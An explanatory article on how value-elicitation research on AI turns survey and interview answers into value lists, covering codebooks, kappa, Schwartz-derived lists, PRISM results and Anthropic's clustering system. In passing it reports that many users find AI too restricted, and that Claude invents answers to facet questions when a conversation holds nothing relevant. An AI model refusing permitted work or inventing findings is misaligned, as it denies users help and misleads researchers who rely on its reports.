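# How codebooks, clustering and question wording decide which human values AI developers see

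## How thousands of answers become a short list of values

Value elicitation means finding out what people consider important in how an AI system behaves, either by asking them or by inferring it from what they say or choose. AI companies and academic researchers do this mostly through surveys, interviews and online votes. When they ask open questions, they get thousands of free-text answers but need a list short enough to publish or to train a model on. So they sort the answers into categories, count the answers in each, and report the most common categories.

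*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reduces 1,500 answers from the PRISM survey to a single table of values. In PRISM, English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described how they would like a language model to behave. Truthfulness comes first, with 49% of respondents asking for it, while 22% ask for usefulness and 22% for politeness. These figures depend on many separate decisions, several of which could reasonably have been made differently.

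Developers use such lists to train and test models. A list can become a constitution, a set of written principles that a developer trains a model to follow. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) made one from statements by American adults. A list can also go into a behaviour specification, a longer document on how a model should act in particular situations, or into a scoring rubric, the checklist that people or other models use to grade a model's answers.

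### Values, codes and clusters

A value is something a person considers important across many situations, such as honesty or privacy. A preference is narrower. It is a liking for one option, such as a particular answer, over another. People's preferences do not always follow their values. Respondents to the PRISM survey asked for truthfulness above everything else, but when Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 PRISM conversations, they found two in which the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

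The difference matters because a standard way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's choices between pairs of answers. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a substitute for values. Their sample came from papers that cite four influential works on training models with human feedback, so the high figure for preferences is not very surprising.

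Researchers count values in text by assigning codes, which are short labels for what a piece of text is about, such as "privacy". The coder may be a person or a language model. The codebook lists all the codes, with their definitions and the rules for applying them. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had language models write codebooks that gave each code a definition, a rule for what it covers, a rule for similar cases it does not cover, and an example. They then added a residual category to each codebook, an "other" code for anything relevant that fits nowhere else.

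Software can also group answers without a codebook. It first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. "Don't sell my data" and "keep my chats to yourself" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be near neighbours. A clustering algorithm then puts texts that lie close together into one group, and a person or a model names the group. Clustering can also group people who voted alike.

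*Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use* describes an Anthropic system that clusters millions of conversations with AI assistants to show what people use them for. On synthetic data with known topics, the system recovered the true distribution with 94% accuracy. Values are probably harder to recover, because people usually name their topic but often don't state the value behind it.

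### What can drop out at each step

Some values are lost at the start, when developers choose whom to ask. A company's own users are the easiest people to reach, but they differ from everybody else. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, surveyed 51,993 Americans for its Public Record, including people who never use AI. Of those non-users, 70% worried about AI taking jobs, compared with 54% of people who use AI at work every day. A survey of only those daily users would have underestimated the national figure of 64% by ten points. PRISM reached people in many countries, but only those who answer online surveys in English, and few of them were in the Global South.

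The wording of the question also affects which values people mention. PRISM asked people to imagine instructing a language model and to describe the characteristics, personality traits or features it should always show. It also invited them to say whether they wanted different behaviour in different settings, with professional help and storytelling as examples, and many respondents wrote about those settings. A question about a chatbot's traits gives people much less reason to bring up electricity use, and only 11 of the 1,500 mentioned protecting the environment.

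Requests for privacy were only slightly more common, at 30. The other 98% may still care what happens to their data. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as "top of mind". People probably mention what has annoyed them lately or what they have read about, and leave out what they take for granted.

The answer format limits what a survey can record. In the Public Record, respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, so anyone with a fourth hope had to leave it out. For fears, they rated their worry about each of 20 possible harms, and Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Curing diseases was the most common hope, at 48%, and job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. Anthropic itself warns that the two figures are not comparable, so they do not show that Americans fear more than they hope. Free-text questions avoid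 a fixed list, but they record only what people think to write.

Cleaning the data can remove more than half of it. Tamme and colleagues started with 1,542 interview records from one organisation. They kept 893 that their software could read, that were not duplicates, and in which the respondent had spoken at least twice and used at least 30 words. They then removed tests, two small sets of interviews, and interviews in the wrong language for one topic, which left 668, or 43% of the original records. Each rule is defensible, but a 30-word minimum excludes terse people and a language rule excludes people who answered in another language, and either group may have had something different to say.

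Judgements about relevance carry a similar risk, because what counts as off-topic depends on what the researchers think the topic is. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of AI personality, the researchers excluded comments they found unclear or off-topic and dropped a theme on technical faults for lack of support.

The codebook determines which distinctions between answers reach the final list. Researchers can code deductively, with codes fixed in advance, or inductively, forming codes as they read. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mostly coded deductively. They started from ValueCompass, a list that draws on a psychological theory of basic values, and added two codes after reading the answers. One of these, for how human a model should seem, covered 229 mentions that would otherwise have had no code of their own. They deliberately left out finer requests about brevity or style of language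 because they wanted higher-level instructions.

Even when a codebook is developed inductively, its categories can depend on which model writes it. Tamme and colleagues gave eight language models the same interviews and instructions, and the average number of codes per codebook ranged from 15 to 25 across models. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 produced separate codes for working hours, for protected time and recovery, and for stress or energy. GPT-4.1 divided the subject into workload intensity, task prioritisation, and fragmentation. An employee's remark about never getting time to recover would be reported under protected time and recovery with the first codebook, but absorbed into workload intensity with the second. Each model wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

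These codebooks also came from only 15 interviews per topic, and the instructions allowed only codes supported by those interviews, so rare concerns could easily be left out. If a concern comes up in one interview in twenty, there is about a 46% chance (0.95^15) that a random sample of 15 includes no mention of it.

After coding the answers, researchers choose which values to discuss, because a summary has room for perhaps ten. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale print the full table but discuss only the ten most requested values, the most disliked one and two controversial ones. Honesty came eleventh with 140 requests, 15 short of the top ten, so they don't discuss it separately. That ranking depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers into codes. A single code for honesty and truthfulness would have put those 140 requests under the top entry, truthfulness, while separate codes for the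 kinds of truthfulness people described (sourced claims, expert consensus, unpopular facts) would have split its 49% into smaller shares.

Finally, somebody names the categories, and most readers see little more than those names. The fifth most requested value in the PRISM table is "National Security Family", with 21%. The label comes from the older theory, and a reader could take it to mean that a fifth of respondents want AI to defend their country. These respondents actually wrote that a model should not harm its users, should be suitable for children and should not help terrorists. "Social Order" in the same table covers remarks about AI guardrails, including complaints about censorship.

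### One hundred answers, three lists

An invented example shows how much the coding rule alone can change the results. Of 100 people, 40 mention both accuracy and privacy but stress accuracy, 20 mention only accuracy, 25 mention only privacy, and 15 mention only respect for religious practice.

| Code | Every code that fits | One main code | One main code, no religious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 60 | 60 |
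| Privacy | 65 | 25 | 25 |
| Respect for religious practice | 15 | 15 | – |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 140 | 100 | 100 |

When coders give each answer every code that fits (multi-label coding), privacy leads accuracy by 65 to 60. When they give the same answers only one main code each (single-label coding), accuracy leads by 60 to 25, because 40 mentions of privacy no longer count.

Multi-label coding shows how many people raise a subject at all, while single-label coding shows what they put first. Both rules are valid, but readers can misread the figures if they don't know which rule the researchers used, or if they compare figures across rules. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports hopes under a single label and concerns under several, so the percentages in the two lists mean different things. Some researchers combine the rules, as in two of the codebooks in *Structured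 AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), which have one exclusive main code per answer plus as many detailed codes as apply.

If the codebook has no religious code, a coder who follows the rules has to put 15 people in "other", and if the published chart leaves out "other", the third most common value in the sample disappears. With single-label coding, an attentive reader could notice that the figures add up to only 85. Multi-label figures offer no such clue because they need not add up to 100, as *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) explicitly notes. Here accuracy and privacy would add up to 125, and nothing would look wrong. A coder who dislikes using "other" might also file the 15 people under politeness because they used the word "respect", and then even the count for "other" would not show that a value was missing.

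The case of those 15 people is a coding omission, in which a value appears in the answers but not in the reported categories. Anyone with the original answers can fix this by adding a code and counting again. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* did so during its trial rounds. When several language models kept choosing "Other" on the same questions, the researchers took it as a sign of a missing category and added codes, including one for gains in confidence.

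Suppose instead that ten of the 100 people care deeply about what AI does to children, but none of them wrote it down because the question was about a chatbot's manners. This is an elicitation omission, a value people hold that never entered the answers because of the question, the format or the sample. Researchers can't recover it by rereading the answers; they have to ask again, with different wording or of different people. Answers lost in cleaning count as coding omissions, since people did give them, but researchers can recover them only if the raw files survive and they are allowed to read them. Tamme and colleagues' transcripts, for instance, belong to the organisation and are not public.

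### How far two coders agree

Counts also depend on who does the coding. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), researchers used GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo to sort German survey answers into a fixed set of categories, and warned that the results could differ greatly from human coding. Those models are now well out of date. In the newer PRISM analysis, a person and a language model agreed on nine of the ten most frequent values, but the model applied codes more freely, which raised its counts.

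The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa. Suppose two people read the same 100 answers and each applies the code "privacy" to 20 of them, with 14 answers in common. Each marked six that the other didn't, so they disagree on 12 answers and agree on 88 (14 that both marked and 74 that neither did). Observed agreement is 0.88.

Much of that agreement would have come about anyway. If each coder gave the label to a random fifth of the answers, both would mark the same answer 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time, and both would pass it over 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Kappa compares the improvement on chance with the largest improvement possible:

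kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.20 / 0.32 = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. Here the coders disagreed on 12 answers, which is 0.375 times the 32 expected by chance.

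The correction matters most for rare codes, and codes for minority values are usually rare. Suppose two coders each apply "religious practice" to two answers out of 100, but to different ones. They agree on the 96 answers that neither gave the code, yet kappa is about −0.02. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a companion measure based only on answers that at least one coder gave the code. It is 0.70 for the privacy code above and zero for the religious one.

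Real studies can also have high raw agreement but a modest kappa. In Smart and colleagues' review, two readers agreed 88.8% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable, with an average kappa of 0.541. They agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines values at all, with a kappa of only 0.221, so the finding that 79% of papers don't define values is rough.

Kappa also assumes that a coder picks exactly one category per answer (Moons and Vandervieren 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters*). With multi-label coding, researchers calculate agreement for each code separately and then combine the results. They may average the kappas, or pool them by averaging observed and chance agreement across codes before applying the formula. Pooling is better at handling codes that nobody used, for which kappa is undefined, and has performed better in simulations. But an overall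 figure can hide a weak code. Pooling the privacy and religious codes above gives about 0.55, which looks acceptable even though the coders did not agree on a single religious answer.

There is no natural pass mark for agreement between coders. *From Fixed to Flexible* aimed for at least 0.60 and reported 0.68 and 0.71 on its two sets of comments, before the coders discussed their disagreements. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report 0.49 between two people, as a weighted average across codes. They attribute much of the disagreement to different readings of a few codes, such as one that combines helpfulness, friendship and love. The 23% they report for that code deserves more caution than a figure for a plainer idea would.

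Even perfect agreement would not show that the codebook is good. Two coders without a religious code could put the same 15 people in "other" every time and score a kappa of 1. Tamme and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, using a related measure that allows several codes per answer. When single models repeated their own coding, average agreement was between 0.76 and 0.92, but agreement between different models using one shared codebook was only about 0.69. A model can very consistently apply categories that leave out a distinction another model would keep.

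Researchers have five main ways of deciding where the categories should come from. Some take a fixed list of values from psychological theory so that they can compare results across studies and countries. Others use clustering and language models to build categories from the answers, so they don't have to guess in advance what people will say. Organisers of online deliberations let the participants do this by writing statements and voting on one another's. Researchers can also ask for values in a defined format from the start, so that less depends on how someone later interprets a free-form answer. Many qualitative researchers regard every codebook as an interpretation, which its makers should explain and defend rather than present as a neutral measurement.

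## Use a fixed list of values taken from theory

Defenders of a fixed list want researchers to set their categories and definitions before reading any responses, and to keep them the same from one study to the next. Suppose one person asks an AI for straight answers, another asks it not to make things up, and a third asks for the same thing in Korean. A researcher has to decide whether these requests express one value or three. If every project decides for itself, nobody can compare the results.

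A shared list lets a team in Seoul and a team in Lagos count the same values. If the codebook stays the same, a survey repeated in five years can show whether people have changed. Critics can recode the answers using the published definitions and check whether they get similar figures. A list from outside also limits how much a developer can influence its own results, because a company that writes its categories after reading the answers may unintentionally choose ones its product already satisfies.

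Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, argue for a shared list on practical grounds. For a dataset called Re3Culture, they collected 6,402 judgements on everyday dilemmas from people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who also ranked the values behind each judgement. Participants mostly chose those values from shared codes, such as "protecting people's dignity and saving face", translated into their own language. The researchers decided against letting participants name values freely because synonyms, culture-specific phrases and different languages would have made the same reasoning look different. Differences in abstraction would have had the same effect, for example if one person wrote "respect" and another "not embarrassing my uncle in front of guests".

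### Rokeach's and Schwartz's lists

Psychologists drew up such lists long before surveys about AI. In 1973 the American psychologist Milton Rokeach published a questionnaire with 18 goals in life, such as freedom, and 18 ways of behaving, such as honesty. Respondents ranked each set by importance. Rokeach had collected the goals from earlier literature, students and interviews in one American city, and the ways of behaving from a list of personality-trait words. Researchers also gave the questionnaire to students in other countries, including Australia and Israel. But Rokeach had no worked-out theory of which values belong together and which conflict.

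In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the needs of individuals as living organisms, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because people who want to get along and keep a group together must hold back impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and for some independence in dealing with others.

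Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values serve similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict when people act on them. Pursuing personal success, for instance, is likely to get in the way of helping others.

| Part of the circle | Basic values | What people who hold them want |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independent thought and action; novelty and challenge |
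| Conservation (opposite openness) | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety and stability; restraint; respect for custom and religion |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Success by social standards; status and control |
| Self-transcendence (opposite self-enhancement) | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of all people and nature; the welfare of those close to them |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |

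Researchers can test this structure. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people filled in a values scale and said whether gay people should be free to live as they wish. Those who valued conformity and tradition agreed less, while those who valued universalism and hedonism agreed more. Schwartz reports evidence for the circular structure from samples in 67 nations. People differ widely in which values they put first, but the same pairs of values, such as tradition and hedonism, seem to conflict almost everywhere (Schwartz, 2022).

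The circle gives a researcher coding answers about AI a check that a home-made list lacks. If the people who asked an AI to respect tradition also tended to ask it to take risks, the researcher would have reason to recheck the coding or the sample.

Schwartz also looked for missing values, which few makers of AI codebooks have done. Local researchers in 18 countries added survey items for values that mattered in their culture and that they thought the list might lack. They assigned each item in advance to one of the ten values. The items correlated with those values as expected, and no eleventh value appeared, but Schwartz writes that nobody can test definitively whether such a list is complete.

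The result is good evidence that the ten values cover people's broad motives, but weaker evidence that they make a good codebook, because coding an item under a broad value can hide what the item was specifically about. For example, privacy belongs under self-direction, but a developer can't learn from a high self-direction score how people want a company to treat their chat logs.

Anyone who wants a fixed list has to choose one. The chapter *Psychology and Value* covers theories by Rokeach, Schwartz, Gouveia, and Vernon and Allport. Schwartz's own list has also changed from the original ten values. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) proposed a refined theory that divides the same circle into 19 narrower values and was meant to explain more than the original ten could.

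The questionnaires have been more stable. Schwartz describes four of them in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*, including a 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses. Yao and colleagues also gave their participants a 21-item version, so researchers can compare the results from four Asian countries with the European ones.

### Lists extended for AI

Schwartz asked people what matters in their own lives, so his list includes some values, such as an exciting life, that few people want for a chatbot. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines 58 specific values from his surveys with values that AI researchers write about. GPT-4o summarised the values in 518 papers on aligning AI with people, and one researcher checked the summaries. Two others removed values that Schwartz already covered or that did not meet his definition of a value. This left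 eleven additions, including truthfulness, utility, customisation and interpretability. These additions reflect what researchers discuss, and the public might have added different ones.

Shen and colleagues worried that rating 69 values would tire survey respondents, so they merged similar values to get 49 statements. "Helpful", "true friendship" and "mature love" became one statement about providing support for others. "National security" and "family security" became one about keeping people free from danger or threat. These mergers do little harm in a questionnaire, since respondents simply rate the statement they see. They cause more trouble when somebody turns the questionnaire into a codebook, because the coder has to fit free text into categories created only to keep a survey short.

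*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines several theories into a pool of 31 values. Ten are Schwartz's, six come from research on national cultures, seven are moral theories, including utilitarianism and Ubuntu, and four come from AI safety. The other four (face, karma, honour and spirituality) are included to represent moral traditions outside the West. The system picks the six values most relevant to a question, has a model write a comment from the standpoint of each, and combines the comments into an answer.

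Zheng and colleagues compared this system with one that always used Schwartz's ten values, testing both on a set of health questions with six small, fairly old models. They measured the percentage of relevant values that an answer covered. The wider pool did better on four models and worse on two, with an average gain of about a third of a percentage point. It helped more with matching the spread of opinion among real people, where it was closer on five models and tied on the sixth. Six values drawn at random from the pool covered less than Schwartz's ten on every model. A longer list therefore seems to help only when the system picks out the relevant values.

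Broad categories can miss specific values, as one of their examples shows. The question was whether to destroy an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, and the reference answer listed protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. The system picked benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement, none of which explicitly covers property or the environment.

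The wider pool also loses Schwartz's structure. Toxicity is a fault, utilitarianism is a theory of ethics and karma is a religious idea, so they can't all be motives on one circle. A defender of Schwartz might add that his theory already covered face, since Shen and colleagues list "public image" among his power values and the refined list of 19 includes face as a separate value. Zheng and colleagues accept that even 31 values may miss some that matter in particular cultures.

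Yao and colleagues also used a shared list, but built it from language model output instead of theory. They considered Schwartz's categories too broad for concrete decisions and his labels unfamiliar to most participants. Self-direction alone can cover creativity, autonomy, freedom of choice and privacy. They clustered 544,447 short value statements, many written by models playing members of different cultures, into 396 plainly worded codes. For each dilemma, participants saw up to 12 codes and could add their own. The codes shown came from values that models had generated for that dilemma, so a value missing from the models' output entered the data only if a participant typed it in.

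The same study tested whether a Schwartz questionnaire predicts how people rank values in a concrete situation. Participants' questionnaire answers put a pair of values in the same order as their ranking in the situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A language model had translated the participants' codes into Schwartz's categories, and errors in that translation may explain part of the weak match.

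Priorities also changed with the subject. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and rights, but the order reversed in questions about personal life choices. A developer therefore can't use a population's general profile to work out how a model should handle a dilemma. This is a limit of abstract questionnaires more than of shared lists, since the researchers could see the reversal only because they had used the same ten categories for both subjects.

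### The PRISM answers under an adapted list

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale started without a list of values. One researcher read all 1,500 PRISM answers and coded 400 of them freely. The researchers then asked a language model to build a codebook by itself, reading the answers one after another, with tools for revising its codes as it went. The first codes were useful and coherent, but as the model read more answers, the codes became too broad or repeated one another, and the model rarely corrected them. The researchers gave up on this approach and looked for an existing list.

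They considered a questionnaire about how people perceive robots and a set of scales for how human a machine seems, but each was too narrow. ValueCompass covered a reasonable share of what the respondents had written, and researchers had already used the theory behind it in many cultures. One person coded every answer with it, marking each value as wanted, rejected, or mixed and unclear. A language model also coded all the answers, and a second person coded a tenth. The definitions are in an appendix, so anyone can repeat the coding.

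Truthfulness was requested by 49% of respondents, and no other value reached 25%. Helpfulness (merged with friendship and love), utility, politeness and protection from danger were each requested by 21% to 23%. Interpretability followed at 19%, prudence at 18%, customisation and equality at 12% each, and interest in different perspectives at 10%. Of the 51 codes, 29 received 12 requests or fewer each. When people describe software, they rarely mention many of the values on a list made largely from human life goals.

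The researchers made five changes to the ValueCompass list. They added codes for simulating a human and for seeking a relationship with the user, and redefined three existing codes. They turned "influence and inspire others" into a code for whether an AI should stay neutral or try to sway its users, and "protect social order" into one for guardrails, moderation and political correctness. They also broadened "enjoy life's pleasures" to include humour.

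| Code | Change | Want it | Mixed | Reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulation | Added | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Relationship seeking | Added | 43 | 2 | 15 |
| Influential | Redefined | 12 | 5 | 265 |
| Social order | Redefined | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Pleasure | Extended | 75 | 2 | 2 |

These five codes account for 17% of mentions in the full results but 396 of the 449 rejections, or 88%. Some of those rejections would have fit the old definitions, but nearly everything the study found about what people do not want from AI comes from the parts of the list that the researchers changed after reading the answers.

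Agreement between coders was moderate. Kappa was 0.49 between the two people, and between the first person and the model it was 0.55 on the same sample and 0.51 on the full set. The first person had seen the model's results before doing the full coding, and noticed that this made them more alert to requests for obedience. The second person worked without those results, so 0.49 is the figure least affected by them.

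That is a modest score for a method whose main advantage is that others can repeat it. For example, under the merged code for helpfulness, friendship and love, someone who reads "be kind and useful" has to decide how much friendship a statement must express to count. The two people also read the customisation code differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale expect that coders who developed the codebook together and discussed their readings would agree more often.

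The shared codes made it possible to compare groups. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and Latin American respondents were about 13 points less likely. Men were about 12 points less likely than other respondents to ask for helpfulness, friendship and love. The researchers had no hypotheses in advance and present these differences as leads for later studies.

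### What "truthful" covered

Most of the people counted in the 49% used a plain word such as "factual" or "accurate". Of those who explained themselves, some wanted the AI to look at all sides and let users form their own opinions, while others wanted claims with sources, preferably expert consensus. A smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking. Others wanted knowledge even when it is unpopular, or asked the AI to reject political correctness where it gets in the way.

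A developer can't satisfy all of them with one rule. A model that follows expert consensus on a contested medical claim would please the second group but might seem censored to the last. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe these differences at length but do not count them, so a developer can't use the 49% to work out which rule more people would prefer.

The list also split related ideas across several codes. Requests for multiple viewpoints had their own code, at 10%. When people wanted an AI to admit uncertainty, the coder used both "prudence" and "interpretability". "Honest" and "truthful" were separate codes because the first comes from Schwartz and the second was added from AI papers. Anyone who wants to know how many people care about not being misled by an AI would have to go back to the answers and recount.

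A codebook made from the answers could also group everything about truth under one large code. But the merger is harder to notice in a fixed list, where the category looks like something psychologists established long ago. Defenders of fixed lists can reasonably reply that a coder may add sub-codes under "truthful" without changing the total, which would keep the results comparable with other studies and still show the disagreement.

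### Empty codes and missing codes

Ten codes in the results have no positive mention: wealth, democracy, forgiveness, inner harmony, meaning in life, reciprocating favours, self-respect, a sense of belonging, social recognition and the beauty of the world. The study's text lists only nine and leaves out democracy. The omission is probably a mistake, but readers interested in AI policy would look for that value.

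Defenders of fixed lists can point to these zeros as a strength. The coder looked for democracy in 1,500 answers and didn't find it. A codebook made only from the answers would have had no code for democracy, so a reader couldn't have told whether nobody mentioned it or the coder hadn't looked for it.

PRISM asked how a language model should behave, and the code with a count of zero was defined as "participate in democracy", which probably few people would ask a chatbot to do. The zero shows that nobody asked for this in reply to that question, but respondents may still have cared about what AI does to elections. A worry about AI spreading political misinformation would have been coded under protection from danger, and a worry about AI steering voters under "influential".

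Brevity, which the researchers had deliberately left without a code, illustrates the opposite problem. The data did contain requests about length and style. The coder put some requests for concise answers under "interpretability", along with requests for plain language and for openness about sources, and counted a request to avoid slang as politeness but a request for Gen Z slang as customisation. The codebook also had no residual category, so a request that fitted none of the 51 codes went unrecorded.

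As a result, the published figures don't show how many of the 1,500 people wanted shorter answers. It could be 20 or 200. For a company deciding how its chatbot should write, that number may be more useful than the zero for inner harmony. Readers can learn a little about the answers from an empty code, but they can't even see that a code is missing.

### Extending the list

The best reply from defenders of fixed lists is that researchers can add to them. Shen and colleagues added 11 values to Schwartz's, and Zheng and colleagues designed their pool so that others can add to it. Yao and colleagues let each participant type in a value that was missing from the options. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found two subjects that ValueCompass did not cover and created codes for them. A gap is therefore a reason to improve the list, and the next study can start from the improved version.

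This works well for additions. A new code for human simulation leaves the old definitions unchanged, so researchers can still compare "polite" or "privacy" with earlier work. Redefining a code can make those comparisons misleading. In ValueCompass, a high rating for "influential" means that people want an AI to inspire others. In the PRISM results, the same name covers bias and attempts to sway users, so the two figures measure different things. It would have been safer to keep the old code as it was, even if it stayed empty, and give neutrality its own code.

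The fixed list made Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's results easier to compare with other studies, but they needed the answers themselves to find out what it lacked. Neither Schwartz's theory nor the 518 papers had led them to expect that people would argue about how human a chatbot should sound. They learned this by reading the answers and coding 400 of them without a list. A team that had applied ValueCompass unchanged would have avoided that work, but it would have had no category for the disagreement.

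## Build the categories from the answers with clustering and language models

One person can read 1,500 short answers and notice that people disagree about how human a chatbot should sound. In one week of December 2025, Anthropic collected 80,508 interviews from Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, which is too many for anyone to read this way. At five minutes a transcript, one reader would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years, to read them all once.

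Supporters of clustering want software to read all the answers and form the categories from what people wrote, because a list made in advance can contain only values that somebody has already thought of. In Anthropic's interviews, about one person in nine complained that AI is too restricted. Someone compiling a list of AI's dangers could easily leave out that complaint. Many people who struggle with focus and organisation described AI as external support for their planning and memory, which a researcher working from a theory of basic values probably wouldn't have looked for.

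A larger sample should also help reveal rare views. If one person in a thousand holds a value, a survey of 1,500 people will include one or two of them, and a coder may well treat their answers as oddities. Among 80,508 people there should be about 80, and if their answers are similar enough, an algorithm can put them in their own group.

Clustering also works on all the answers together, so it avoids the trouble Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had with a language model that built its codebook one answer at a time.

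Privacy is another reason to have software read users' conversations. People tell chatbots about illnesses and divorces, so a company studying what its users care about has good reason to keep its staff from reading them. Anthropic's system shows researchers only groups of conversations. *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use* reports an audit of 5,000 conversations in which no group contained private data.

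The method is also fast. In *Compacting*, Benn Stancil compares Anthropic's interviews with *Voices of the Poor*, a World Bank study from the late 1990s. The World Bank study covered 60,000 participants in 23 countries and took almost 400 people two years, while Anthropic's took 25 people three months.

### From a conversation to a named cluster

Anthropic introduced its clustering system in 2024 as Clio and now calls it Anthropic Insights. In 2026 three outside groups used it to study how people use Claude: a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the system works and how its results can mislead.

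| Step | What the system does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Draws conversations at random | Which products, users and weeks to include |
| Question | Claude reads each conversation and answers the researchers' questions, known as facets | What to ask, and whether "nothing notable" is a possible answer |
| Summary and embedding | Claude's short answer becomes a list of numbers | How Claude should phrase the answer, and which embedding model to use |
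| Clustering | An algorithm sorts the answers into groups | How many groups to make |
| Name | Claude compares answers inside a group with answers outside it, then writes a name and description | What the naming instructions ask for |
| Hierarchy | Claude proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each group to one and renames the result | How many levels to have, and how broad to make them |
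| Minimum size | The system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, or merges small groups | The minimum |

Only open-ended questions need clustering. If the researchers ask a multiple-choice question, or ask for a number, the system simply counts the answers.

The clustering algorithm is k-means, where k is the number of groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its answers, and repeats until the groups settle. In doing so it tries to make this total as small as possible:

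total = sum over all answers of (distance from the answer to the centre of its group)²

An invented example shows why the number of groups, k, matters. Suppose 600 people want AI to speed up their work, 300 want more time with their family, and 100 want more time for prayer. Suppose also that the embeddings of these wishes are the single numbers 0, 10 and 13, although real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. With three groups, each wish gets its own group, and the total squared distance from the answers to their group averages is zero. With two groups, combining family and prayer gives the lowest total, 675, while either of the other pairings gives more than 14,000. A model would probably name the combined group something like "more personal time", and readers would never learn that 100 people had asked for time to pray.

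The researchers' question can also produce findings that have no basis in the conversations. Claude answers every question, even when the conversation contains nothing relevant. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running and might decide that somebody who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer sitting down. A researcher who asked "What does this user value?" without allowing "none" would presumably get a value for somebody who wanted a pasta recipe. Anthropic therefore recommends including a "nothing notable" option, or first selecting the relevant conversations with a separate classifier, a model that sorts texts into set categories.

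Naming the clusters also introduces bias. Anthropic instructs Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to point out problems when asked to describe harms. It can label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". These instructions help Anthropic find misuse, but they suit a study of values less well. A cluster of people who want a warm, friendly chatbot could get a name about emotional dependence.

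When Anthropic checked clusters by hand for the original Clio paper, about 3% of conversations did not clearly match their cluster's description. That check and the synthetic-data test, which found 94% accuracy, covered only conversation topics. Anthropic warns against using either figure as evidence that clusters about a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state are accurate, and the same caution should apply to clusters of values.

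Cluster sizes are also unreliable. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Small changes in how Claude phrases its answers can split one topic across several clusters, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends using clusters to find topics, and a classifier with set categories to measure how often each one comes up.

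The minimum cluster size protects privacy. If a cluster contained only three people, someone who knew one of them might recognise that person and learn something private. Anthropic gave researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the three groups' results, and they could not. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially in future studies. That is reasonable, but a higher minimum removes more of the small groups that supporters hope a large sample will reveal. The 80 people from the earlier example could form a clear cluster and still be left out of the published results.

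Anthropic's staff also reviewed every open-ended cluster before sharing it. They removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of each group's clusters, mostly for privacy or quality reasons, or because a description explained how users had got around safeguards. They also removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading clusters.

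### Clustering values and reasons

*Values in the Wild* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, applied this approach to values. The researchers took about 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that involved some subjective judgement. A model then identified the values Claude expressed in its replies. The researchers found 3,307 distinct values and organised them into a hierarchy with five groups at the top: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge), social, protective and personal.

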